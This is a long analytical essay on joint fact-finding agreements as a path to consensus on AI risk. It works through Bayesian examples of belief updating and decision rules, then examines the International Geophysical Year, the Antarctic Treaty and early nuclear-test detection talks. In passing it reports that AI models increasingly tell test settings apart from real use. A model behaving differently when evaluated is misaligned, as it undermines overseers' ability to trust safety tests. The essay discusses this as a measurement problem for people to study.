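# Agreements to investigate jointly as a step toward consensus on AI risk

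## What a joint investigation can and cannot settle

In a joint investigation agreement, parties who dispute a fact commit to producing evidence on it together, through shared measurement, testing or research. The parties may be governments, companies or camps of experts. They must agree on how to find out more, but not on how great a danger is or what to do about it. Governments have made such agreements on detecting nuclear tests and on acid rain, and since 2024 public institutes from several countries have tested artificial intelligence (AI) models together.

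The dispute over AI is partly factual. Some researchers and officials expect advanced AI systems to cause severe harm, for instance by helping novices make biological weapons or by acting outside human control. Others think such outcomes are unlikely, or worry more about hasty rules. Researchers could in principle measure much of what divides the two groups, such as whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing or whether a safeguard holds under attack. Parties who cannot agree on a policy might therefore still agree on a study, and that might make it easier to agree on a policy later.

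Mediators in environmental disputes call this practice joint fact-finding. MIT's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes a process in which the parties together choose the technical questions, work out how to answer them, commission studies from experts they all trust, and receive and evaluate the results. Otherwise, each side tends to collect its own experts and data and discount everyone else's. The early steps probably matter most, because a party that didn't help choose the questions or the experts has an easy excuse to reject the answers.

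### Two things it resembles

An assessment reviews existing studies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel likewise synthesises and analyses existing research on non-military AI and sets no rules.

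Assessments are useful partly because they show where evidence is missing. But they cannot supply that evidence, and a reader who distrusted the underlying studies has little reason to trust a summary of them. A joint investigation can try to gather the missing evidence, which an agreed research agenda does not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises what AI researchers across the world agree is worth studying, which is useful to know before designing a study, but it does not commit anyone to carry one out with a rival.

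In a negotiation over action, the parties bargain over what each will do, such as how far to cut emissions, which weapons tests to give up, or which AI models to hold back. If they succeed, they are obliged to do what they agreed. The parties to an investigation have no obligation to act on its findings unless they have said beforehand what they will do about them. It is easy to blur the two, and a government under pressure to negotiate may find it convenient to do so by offering a study instead.

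### Cruxes

Whether a study can change someone's mind depends on what their opinion rests on. A crux is a question whose answer would change what a party believes or would do about the larger dispute. The term comes from a technique for handling disagreements developed by instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes it has crocodiles and the other believes it has none. If both would change their minds about swimming on learning they were wrong about the crocodiles, the crocodiles are a crux for both, and they should go and look.

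Suppose instead that the worried swimmer also fears the currents. That swimmer will stay out of the water even if a survey finds no crocodiles, and the other may feel cheated. Joint studies can fail in this way even when the science is sound. The parties may measure something that is a crux for only one of them, or for neither, often because it is what they could agree to measure.

### A worked example

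Suppose two parties disagree about whether a new AI model has a dangerous trait, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Party A puts the probability at 40%, and party B puts it at 5%. Both accept a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the model has the trait and 10% of the time if it does not.

How far should a positive result move them? The measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

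odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A starts at odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667. A positive result multiplies this by 8 to give 5.33, a probability of about 84%. B starts at 5 to 95, or 0.053, and ends at 0.42, a probability of about 30%. Each further positive multiplies the odds by 8 again if the tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the next more likely. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, so it lowers the odds.

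| Results | Party A | Party B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| One positive | 84% | 30% | 55 |
| Two positives | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| Three positives | 99.7% | 96% | 3 |
| One negative | 13% | 1% | 12 |

After one positive result, A and B are further apart in percentage points than when they began, though neither has made a mistake. A's odds start at about 12.7 times B's and stay at that ratio after every result, because both parties multiply their odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points widens and then closes only because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 100%. An observer who polled the parties after the first test would conclude that the exercise had polarised them, although two more positive results would have brought them almost into agreement.

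Suppose that A and B had agreed, before the test, to act if the probability of the trait exceeded 25%, for example by keeping the model off the market until its maker had added safeguards. This is a decision rule, a commitment made before anyone knows the results about how the parties will respond to them. At the start, A's estimate is above 25% and B's is below it. One positive result puts both above the threshold, at 84% and 30%, and one negative result puts both below it, at 13% and 1%. After a single test, then, the parties agree on what to do whichever way it comes out, even though their estimates still differ widely after a positive.

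AI companies already write rules of this form for themselves. Bengio and colleagues call them if-then commitments, under which a developer applies specified safeguards if a model reaches a predefined level of some dangerous capability. In 2025 several developers applied extra safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had reached such a level, so they were acting on a probability well short of certainty. But these commitments are mostly voluntary promises by one party. The developer usually picks the threshold and runs the test, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

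### Why the parties should settle the test first

Everything above assumes B accepts that a positive is eight times more likely if the trait is present. If B thinks a positive is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and B stays at 5% however many positives there are. B can also come to think this after seeing the result. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of an economist who believes that peers have little influence on people. When shown an estimate of a large influence, this economist is more likely to judge the data or the method unreliable.

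People who investigate jointly can still disagree without either side acting in bad faith. A result in statistics shows that two people who watch the same endless run of evidence will come to agree, however far apart they start, if the evidence is informative and they know how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agreement depends heavily on the second condition. For any model of this kind, some vanishingly small uncertainty about what the results mean is enough to make both people nearly certain that they will end up significantly apart. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a simple example in which each observer expects an informative source to produce a slightly different long-run share of positives, so any share that convinces one of them looks like noise to the other.

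Whether agreement breaks down depends on the shape of the uncertainty. Even where it does, Acemoglu and colleagues show that the two people's beliefs can be very close for long stretches in the middle of the process, if the uncertainty is small enough. Real investigations stop after a limited number of results, so the middle may be the part that matters. But the theorem describes ideal reasoners, and real people do worse. When sceptics and worried experts studied AI risk together, their estimates barely converged.

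Even a small doubt about the test can keep repeated positive results from persuading B. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is broken and comes out positive on every model. One positive now takes B from 5% to about 19%, and a second to just under 25%. The third takes B back down to 23%, and after ten positives in a row B is at 9%, because a long unbroken run makes it more likely that the test is broken. B never reaches the threshold for action. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point with a search for a secret weapons programme. Nuclear residue at three sites would look like strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

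The parties can easily fix this by first running the test on a model that both know lacks the trait. One negative there rules out B's suspicion, and three positives on the disputed model then take B to 96%, as in the table. If they wait until the disputed result is in, each will have a reason to argue over which model is a fair comparison. Nobody can yet state error rates for most AI safety tests as confidently as the example assumes. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks do not accurately measure what they are meant to, and that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A joint investigation may therefore also have to examine the test itself.

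The parties also need to agree on the decision rule early because a threshold they have signed is harder to move later if they dislike the result. *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, an article on joint fact-finding, opens with a remark by Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican congressman who chaired the House Science Committee. He joked as he retired in 2006 that people in Washington favour science-based decisions until the scientific consensus becomes politically inconvenient.

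### Disputes that evidence leaves open

The 25% threshold in the example was arbitrary, and the parties might disagree about it. Suppose acting has a downside of size C and prevents a harm of size H if the trait is real. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the trait exceeds C divided by H. A party that thinks the harm is four times as bad as the downside will therefore act above 25%, while one that thinks it is only twice as bad will wait for 50%. Some of that difference is factual, but much of it concerns values, such as how to weigh deaths against lost medical progress, or people living now against people in the future. Strong enough evidence can lead both parties to act despite this disagreement, since three positive results also raise B's probability above 50%. But evidence cannot show which threshold is right, and no probability will persuade a party that thinks acting would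 do more harm than it prevents.

Parties can also agree on the facts and the threshold but still disagree about who should bear the costs. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the harms from AI fall on outsiders, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Governments face a similar choice if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures. A shared finding of 99% would not change these incentives. It might even worsen the dispute over costs, because parties could no longer use doubts about the science to hide their reluctance to bear them.

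Another issue is trust in whoever holds the data. Liang describes a standard example from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor must tell the truth but may choose which forensic tests to run. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge knows this and convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without evidence and convict only the 30 guilty defendants with perfect evidence. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, does better with a less precise test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

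Nobody lied, and the judge understood the test. Yet the judge was right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same as if he had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The evidence led to twice as many convictions as a perfect test would have, without making the verdicts more accurate. AI developers are in a similar position to the prosecutor. They know what data went into a model, what problems came up in development and how it did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Some also have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine. For the most advanced models, independent replication would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders who help choose the tests and can run them themselves are in a better position than the judge, but they still depend on the developer for access to the right model.

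Governments can distrust an investigating body before it has found anything. The General Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against (Euronews, 2026). The panel did not release its first report until 1 July (IPS, 2026), so the United States could not have been objecting to its findings.

Practitioners of joint fact-finding make fairly modest claims for it. *Building shared understanding and advancing shared governance through multi-stakeholder joint fact finding*, a conference abstract that compares cases on renewable energy sites, desalination and climate adaptation, concludes that the method can narrow disputes over data but "cannot provide the answer". It is useful for getting the parties past the facts to their differences over interests, priorities and tolerance of risk, but they may still not reach a decision even if the investigation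 succeeds completely.

### When waiting is worth it

An investigation takes time, and often one party wants to hold off any decision until it reports. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. A simple rule helps. Waiting is worthwhile only if

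chance that the findings change the decision × loss that a better decision avoids > cost of delay

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a study will change the decision, that the better decision would avoid a loss of $100 billion, and that each year of delay costs $10 billion. The study is then worth 30% of $100 billion, or $30 billion, which justifies waiting at most three years. If the study would take five years, the parties should decide now with the evidence they have. They can still run the study and revise the decision when the results come in.

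People tend to skip the first number. If no finding would change the decision, because the dispute is really about values or because one party will reject any unwelcome result, the left side is zero and no delay is justified. Putting off a decision until the research is finished, whether or not the research could change it, is postponement, though it can look like prudence to outsiders. A decision rule is the best way to tell the two apart, because parties who can write down which result would lead to which action have shown that the findings could matter.

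The parties may also disagree on the numbers. In the worked example, A gives a 62% chance to a negative result, which would reverse A's preference for acting, while B gives only a 13.5% chance to a positive result, which would reverse B's preference for doing nothing. The loss from delay can also differ between parties. A party that bears only 2 of the 10 lost each year, and counts the same benefit of 30, could accept a wait of up to fifteen years. If a provisional safeguard halves the yearly loss, the same study justifies a wait of up to six years instead of three.

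The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, and major legislation typically takes years, so a slow study of one model may describe something few people still use by the time it is published. The chance that its findings change the decision then falls with every year of waiting. The simple rule treats that chance as fixed, so following it will lead to too much delay.

### Five questions for every case

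To judge a joint investigation, one needs to know whether it aimed at a crux, whether the parties had reason to trust the measurements, and whether the results moved anyone. The date of the decision matters as well, because governments sometimes act before the findings are in, or long afterwards and for other reasons. The same five questions therefore apply to every case, historical or current:

1. What did the parties dispute?
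2. Who measured, and who held the evidence?
3. What did they find?
4. Did any party change its position?
5. How long did it take to reach a binding decision?

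## The International Geophysical Year and the Antarctic Treaty

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a worldwide programme of earth science that ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and twelve of those countries worked in Antarctica. On 1 December 1959, the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserved the continent for peaceful use. People often cite this sequence to show that rivals who study something together can go on to agree about it politically. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for joint investigation, so it matters how much the shared research contributed to the treaty.

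### How the programme worked

The International Geophysical Year began as a proposal for a third International Polar Year. Lloyd Berkner, an American physicist, suggested it in April 1950 at a dinner in Silver Spring, Maryland, for the visiting British geophysicist Sydney Chapman. In the first two polar years, 1882–83 and 1932–33, scientists from several countries had made coordinated observations of the polar regions. The third would be held in 1957–58, coinciding with a peak in sunspot activity. The International Council of Scientific Unions, an umbrella body for the world's scientific societies, approved the plan in 1951 and widened it from the poles to the whole earth. The Soviet Academy of Sciences joined in 1954, the year after Stalin's death.

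A special committee under Chapman chose the subjects, eventually fourteen, including weather, glaciers, earthquakes, the oceans and the upper atmosphere. Observers in many places had to measure the same things at the same time in comparable ways, so the organisers agreed on instruments and procedures, and on "World Days" when stations everywhere took extra readings. According to *Frozen Empires* (Howkins, 2008), a history of the quarrel between Britain, Argentina and Chile over Antarctica, observers at each of Argentina's eight permanent Antarctic stations spent three hours a day watching the night sky for auroras with standard colour filters, and longer on World Days. Each government planned and paid for its own work, so the countries never had to agree on a common budget.

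They did have to agree on what to do with the data. Much of the material from the 1932–33 polar year had disappeared in the Second World War. In April 1957 the organisers therefore set up World Data Centers, one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union, and a third divided among Western Europe, Australia and Japan. Each was to hold a complete set, and the host countries agreed to exchange data freely and openly, according to the UK Antarctic Heritage Trust's *What was the International Geophysical Year?* Keeping several copies protected the data against loss. It also made it less necessary to trust whoever held the data, because a government could not easily suppress or alter a result once its rival had a copy.

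Politics still limited who took part and what they shared. The People's Republic of China stayed out to protest Taiwan's participation. Satellites were contentious because the rockets that launched them could also carry warheads. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 as part of its IGY work, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 early the next year. Both countries published findings from their satellites but never fully shared the raw signals or information about the rockets. American officials also complained that Soviet scientists readily shared weather readings but withheld oceanographic data.

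Governments had their own reasons for joining. While Berkner was promoting the programme, he was also writing a report on science and foreign relations for the US State Department, whose secret annex said that more international contact would help gather intelligence. By January 1958 the Central Intelligence Agency was studying the Soviet contribution to see what Soviet scientists could do. These motives don't seem to have spoiled the measurements. Howkins, who is sceptical about much else in the story, finds that Antarctic data sharing lived up to the rhetoric.

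### Rival claims and the Paris understanding

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America. In 1952 Argentine troops fired warning shots at a British party there. A year later British marines seized two Argentine sailors on Deception Island and destroyed their hut. Britain took Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but both refused to accept the court's jurisdiction. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

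The parties were arguing about who had discovered, occupied and administered the land, and whether that gave them a right to it. Research served as evidence of ownership, because a country that mapped a coast or manned a weather station could say it was acting as the owner. This made the IGY's plan to put stations all over the continent awkward from the start, since any station in a rival's sector might later support a claim.

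The twelve countries met in Paris in July 1955 to plan the Antarctic work and reached a "Gentleman's Agreement" that nothing done for the IGY would have any bearing on sovereignty. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Around the world in 365 days* gives the popular version, in which the countries set aside their quarrels over territory because they realised these would undermine the research.

Howkins gives a less flattering account of the rule that made the research possible. Argentina and Chile proposed it because they feared that open access for foreign scientists would weaken their territorial claims. The French chairman, Georges Laclavère, at first rejected it for bringing politics into a scientific body. But the Soviet Union had just announced that it would come to Antarctica, and the other delegations worried that it would use its stations to claim territory. The proposal offered at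 least a token defence against that.

The IGY succeeded in getting countries to take part in Antarctic research, but it did not stop them competing. The number of bases in Antarctica rose from 20 in 1955 to 48 during the IGY, and the twelve countries spent an estimated $280 million on research there. The chief Soviet delegate told the Paris meeting that his country would build a base at the South Pole. When he learned that the Americans had already chosen that site, he immediately settled for the point farthest from any ocean. Britain and the United States both put stations close to Argentina's Belgrano base. When Argentina objected that these would duplicate its own observations, British scientists replied that they would concentrate on the upper atmosphere. The Argentine objection had scientific merit, since large parts of the continent had no station. Britain, Argentina and Chile built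 no bases outside the areas they claimed.

### From secret talks to a conference

In August 1957, about a month after the IGY began, officials from Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand began meeting secretly in Washington to discuss Antarctica's political future. They wanted to counter the growing Soviet presence and resolve the three-way dispute over the Peninsula. They also wanted to keep the question out of the United Nations, where India had tried to raise it in 1956 and which might have placed Antarctica under some form of international trusteeship.

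The four disagreed with each other. The Americans at first wanted a regime without the Soviet Union, which the British thought untenable. Australia, which had Soviet bases inside its sector, resisted any internationalisation that included the Soviet Union. In January 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and his New Zealand counterpart, Walter Nash, concluded that no general settlement was possible on the basis of national claims. Macmillan said the British idea was to "freeze" the claims.

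Research also gave the four a way to choose which countries to invite. At one meeting Lord Hood, the British representative, suggested admitting only countries with "a direct and substantial interest" in Antarctica, which would keep out what he called "Soviet puppets and other undesirables". In practice, the countries with such an interest were those doing research there. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY. This left out India without anyone having to give a political reason.

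Preparatory talks began in June 1958 and ran to some sixty sessions. For months the Soviet delegation would discuss only procedure, and Argentina and Chile opened with long statements of their rights. The full conference met on 15 October 1959 and nearly failed several times. French government lawyers doubted that France could legally accept the freezing of claims. Argentina refused to accept complete freedom of research because its public would see it as a surrender of territory. New Zealand resolved this by proposing to limit the freedom to what the countries had practised during the IGY, and the treaty kept that wording.

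Argentina then proposed a ban on all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The United States objected that the subject belonged to the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. Experts had met in 1958 to study how to detect tests in preparation for those talks. The Soviet Union unexpectedly wanted a stricter ban than Argentina's. At the end of November nobody was sure there would be a treaty, but on 1 December the twelve countries signed one that prohibits all nuclear explosions there.

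### What the twelve countries agreed

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which the United Nations published, has fourteen articles. None depends on anything scientists had found out about Antarctica.

Article II continues the freedom of scientific investigation and cooperation "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". Article III turns the programme's practices into obligations to exchange research plans, exchange scientists between expeditions and stations, and make observations and results freely available. These obligations apply only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves a government some room to hold things back.

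Article IV deals with the territorial claims. Signing the treaty does not renounce a claim, weaken the basis for one, or affect whether a country recognises anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing that anyone does in Antarctica can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The article makes the Paris understanding binding and extends it from eighteen months of research to every activity on the continent. This removes the main reason to object to a neighbour's station, since the station no longer counts as evidence of a claim.

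The treaty's vagueness about ownership helped governments defend it at home. President Arturo Frondizi, who had to get the treaty through a hostile Argentine Congress, argued that its mention of existing claims gave Argentina's a kind of international recognition. British ministers could present the same text as an honourable way out of an expensive contest. Both readings were tenable because the drafters had deliberately avoided choosing between them.

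Under Article VII, any country with a full vote may appoint its own citizens as observers and send them anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may enter every station and inspect all equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Each party must also give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel it sends.

Article IX sets up regular meetings at which the voting countries recommend further measures to their governments. A measure takes effect only when all of those governments have approved it. The original twelve countries keep their votes permanently. A country that joins later may vote only while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. In *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, Leary and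 Jabour describe science as a "currency or price" that states have to pay. By 2024 the treaty had 58 parties, and 29 of them had a vote.

### Did the science produce the treaty?

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve for the treaty. Howkins names Stephen Martin, Dian Olson Belanger, Stephen Pyne and Tom Griffiths among those who have presented it as a triumph of science over politics. There is a reasonable case for that view. The treaty's preamble praises the cooperation of the IGY and describes the treaty as a way to continue it. Soviet meteorologists had spent the winter at an American base, and Americans at a Soviet one, at a time when such contact was rare. Under the Paris understanding, countries had also worked side by side for eighteen months without anyone using a station to support a territorial claim, so negotiators had some reason to think a permanent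 version would hold too.

However, the programme's success can't fully explain the treaty, because the four governments began their secret talks in August 1957, before the programme could have produced much goodwill or many results. The treaty's central idea was older still. In 1948, Chile had proposed suspending all claims for five or ten years, but no other government agreed. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica*, a strategic reading of the treaty, credits the Chilean idea of freezing claims with making agreement possible. It describes the main American fear at the time as a Soviet claim that would extend the Cold War to the continent.

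The idea was available in 1948, so something else must have changed by 1958, most obviously that the Soviet Union now had bases in Antarctica and intended to stay. It had sent whaling expeditions and demanded in 1950 to take part in any settlement, but the IGY gave it a respectable reason to build there and a large audience, so the scientific programme helped create the problem that the treaty solved. Fear of the Soviet Union also brought Argentina and Chile into the negotiations, and British and American diplomats exploited that fear.

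The shared work did not turn the participants into internationalists either. Antonello, in *Australia, the International Geophysical Year and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, argues that the IGY was not a major break for Australia, and that its government held stubbornly to territorial sovereignty throughout. General Ramón Cañas, who had led Chile's planning for the IGY, came to regret it. He complained that "the weapon is science" in the struggle for Antarctica, and that Chile was losing rights with each new accord.

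One finding did matter, which was the absence of valuable minerals. After the Suez crisis of 1956, Macmillan's government reviewed which colonies were worth keeping. Its report of May 1957 put the cost of the British survey that upheld the Antarctic claim at £200,000 a year from the taxpayer, on top of the revenue from whaling taxes. The main economic reason to keep paying was the chance of valuable minerals, which officials expected to judge better once they had the IGY results. This was close to a decision rule, but it was private and bound nobody.

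The scientists found no minerals that anyone could profitably extract, and their measurements showed that the ice was too thick and the weather too hostile for mining. Howkins argues that these findings helped convince British officials that exclusive control of the territory was not worth its cost. He adds that officials came to this view gradually, that the whaling industry was collapsing at the same time, and that they had begun to doubt the value of the claim before the IGY started. The official programme did not include a search for minerals, because its organisers had left out geology and mapping for fear of setting off a rush for territory, but countries did that work alongside it.

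Officials in Washington were making a similar calculation. The navy's representative on the National Security Council had advised against making any claim until the research showed what resources there were. American interest in claiming the one unclaimed sector fell when scientists came to think it was mostly under water.

The same results changed very little in Argentina and Chile. Raúl Juliet, Chile's foreign minister, had said in 1947 that even if the Chilean sector held nothing but cold and desolate land, Chile would have a duty to defend it as part of its own soil. The land's value was therefore a crux for Britain but not for Argentina or Chile. Both believed the territory was theirs whatever it contained, so no survey could have changed their positions.

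Ownership of Antarctica is therefore as unsettled as it was in 1959. Davis (2021), in *Resurgent geopolitics in Antarctica*, counts seven unresolved claims, and the United States and Russia still reserve a right to the whole continent. The signatories agreed to set the question aside, and research became the accepted way to maintain a presence in Antarctica and have a say in its governance. Nobody had designed the science to settle ownership, so I would not call this a failure of the science. On this evidence, strategic interest explains why governments wanted a treaty, and the IGY explains much of its form, including the list of members, the wording on free research and the freeze on claims, for which the IGY set a precedent.

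### The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa

Another part of the programme produced a much more important finding, which governments took decades to act on. In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and forests. His instrument measured how much infrared light the carbon dioxide in an air sample absorbed, and he checked it regularly against reference gases of known concentration. The first readings were about 313 parts per million.

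Within a few years the record clearly showed that the concentration fell each summer as plants in the northern hemisphere grew, and rose again as they decayed. It also showed that each year's average was higher than the last. By 1992 the average had reached about 356 parts per million. That year, 34 years after Keeling's first reading, governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, but it set no binding limits on their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding limits, and only for industrialised countries.

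The measurements were excellent, but they established only that carbon dioxide was rising. Governments still had to consider how much warming would follow, what it would cost to cut emissions and who should pay, and measuring carbon dioxide could not answer the last two questions. In 1958 no governments were negotiating about the climate, and none had said what it would do if carbon dioxide rose, so it would be unfair to call the delay a broken promise. But the case is strong evidence against the looser belief that good shared data will lead to a decision by itself.

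Another IGY station had a quicker effect. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, based on measurements at Halley, the base Britain had built near Argentina's. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Talks were already under way, and industry could replace those chemicals far more easily than it could replace coal and oil, so governments needed less certainty before they acted.

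### How far the analogy with AI holds

The biggest difference from AI is that a government lost very little it could use by giving up the prospect of exclusive control over Antarctica. By 1958 the continent had no known minerals worth mining, a failing whaling industry and no permanent population. Its military value lay mostly in keeping rivals from using it. Companies already earn large sums from advanced AI, and armed forces want it, so a government that agreed to hold back would be giving up something valuable. Howkins points out that nobody can know what would have happened if scientists had found exploitable minerals in Antarctica. The organisers of the IGY were worried enough about that possibility to keep geology off the programme.

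A joint programme on AI would be easier to start if its organisers made the same choice and left out the capabilities that governments and companies most want to protect. But those are often the capabilities that worried parties most want measured, such as the ability to break into computer systems. A programme without them might produce excellent data and still leave the main dispute unresolved.

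A freeze is also harder to apply to AI. A territorial claim stays as it is if nobody does anything, so the Antarctic powers could suspend the argument and carry on with their work. AI developers change the disputed technology every few months. If the parties agreed to set the question aside, development would continue, and stopping it would require the concessions they had hoped to postpone. Inspection is harder as well. An observer can walk into an Antarctic station and see whether it contains missiles. A trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy, and an inspector cannot tell what it can do by looking at the building that houses it.

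Some of these arrangements would still work for AI. The most useful may be the Paris understanding. Two governments that disagree about AI could state in advance that by taking part in joint tests they do not admit that a model is dangerous or accept anyone's right to regulate it. This would remove one reason to stay away. They could also keep copies of the results in both countries, as the World Data Centers did, and give votes in a joint body only to those who contribute research.

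The treaty has also lasted through harder conditions than those in which the twelve countries signed it. Britain and Argentina kept working within it during the Falklands War of 1982. When mining began to look possible, governments negotiated a convention in 1988 to regulate it, then abandoned the convention and in 1991 signed a protocol that bans mining. An agreement made while little is at stake can apparently survive when the stakes rise. It is probably too late to make such an agreement on AI as a whole, but it may still be possible on narrower matters, such as common testing methods, where no party yet has much to lose.

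### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** They disputed who owned Antarctica and whether anyone could. This was mainly a question of legal title and national feeling, although Britain also wanted to know whether its sector was worth keeping.
2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** Each country's scientists measured by common methods, and data centres in rival countries held copies. Governments ran their mapping and mineral surveys separately.
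3. **What did they find?** They learned a great deal about ice, weather and the upper atmosphere, and they found no minerals worth extracting. Nothing they found bore on who owned the land.
4. **Did any party change its position?** Britain stopped insisting on exclusive control, partly because of the missing minerals. Argentina and Chile kept their view of their rights and signed because they feared being left out.
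5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** The twelve signed the treaty 29 months after the IGY began, and it came into force on 23 June 1961, just under four years after the start. They have never decided the question of ownership.

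## Detecting nuclear tests: the 1958 expert conference and the 1988 joint experiment

The scientists who worked in Antarctica never studied the question that divided their governments, but scientists have twice tried to do so on nuclear testing. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes, could be used to police a ban on underground nuclear tests. They agreed on a report in under eight weeks, but by January the two sides were arguing over whether it still held. A joint experiment in 1988 addressed a much narrower question. The United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site to see how well they could judge its size, and the treaty this concerned took effect just over two years later.

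An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so anyone monitoring a test ban has to detect the shaking and then identify its cause. If a treaty limits the size of tests instead of banning them, the monitor must also estimate the yield, the energy released by an explosion, usually given in kilotons (kt) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. The main difficulty was identifying explosions in 1958 and estimating their yield in the 1980s.

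### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout had led the public to press for a test ban. The United States would not sign one without a working control system. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to monitor a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused because he considered the matter political rather than scientific. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

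The two governments understood this sentence differently, according to Richards and Zavales's (1996) history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban treaty, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Soviet government thought a treaty would follow and the experts only had to arrange the details. The American government thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation therefore included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The governments had not said how reliable monitoring would have to be, or what they would do if the experts found it reliable enough.

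The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent experts, but Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder, partly because the experts had seismic records from only one underground test, Rainier, a 1.7 kt American explosion in Nevada in September 1957.

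The experts at the 1958 conference relied on a method called first motion to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, should move the ground upward at every station. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should move downward first at some stations. Western experts pointed out that a host country could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

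The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations, a number the Soviet delegation called unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

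The agreement on 5 kt was a compromise, and the experts had no mandate to decide whether smaller secret tests would matter militarily. They also expected that, even with the system in place, some earthquakes would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion. Soviet experts estimated 20 such earthquakes a year, and American experts estimated 100. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the final report, which gave the range. The West wanted every such event to lead to an on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, and every member to have a veto. The experts left that disagreement to the diplomats and did not discuss deliberate cheating.

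### New data and the cavity theory

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October, and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out tests in the remaining weeks. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions, whose signals were only about 60% as strong as seismologists had expected from the Rainier records.

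Senior American officials discussed the problem on 30 December. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a working group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kt explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kt. Seismometers could still detect most of the smaller explosions, but first motion was harder to read, so many more earthquakes would look suspicious. James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, cautioned that further tests might raise or lower the estimate.

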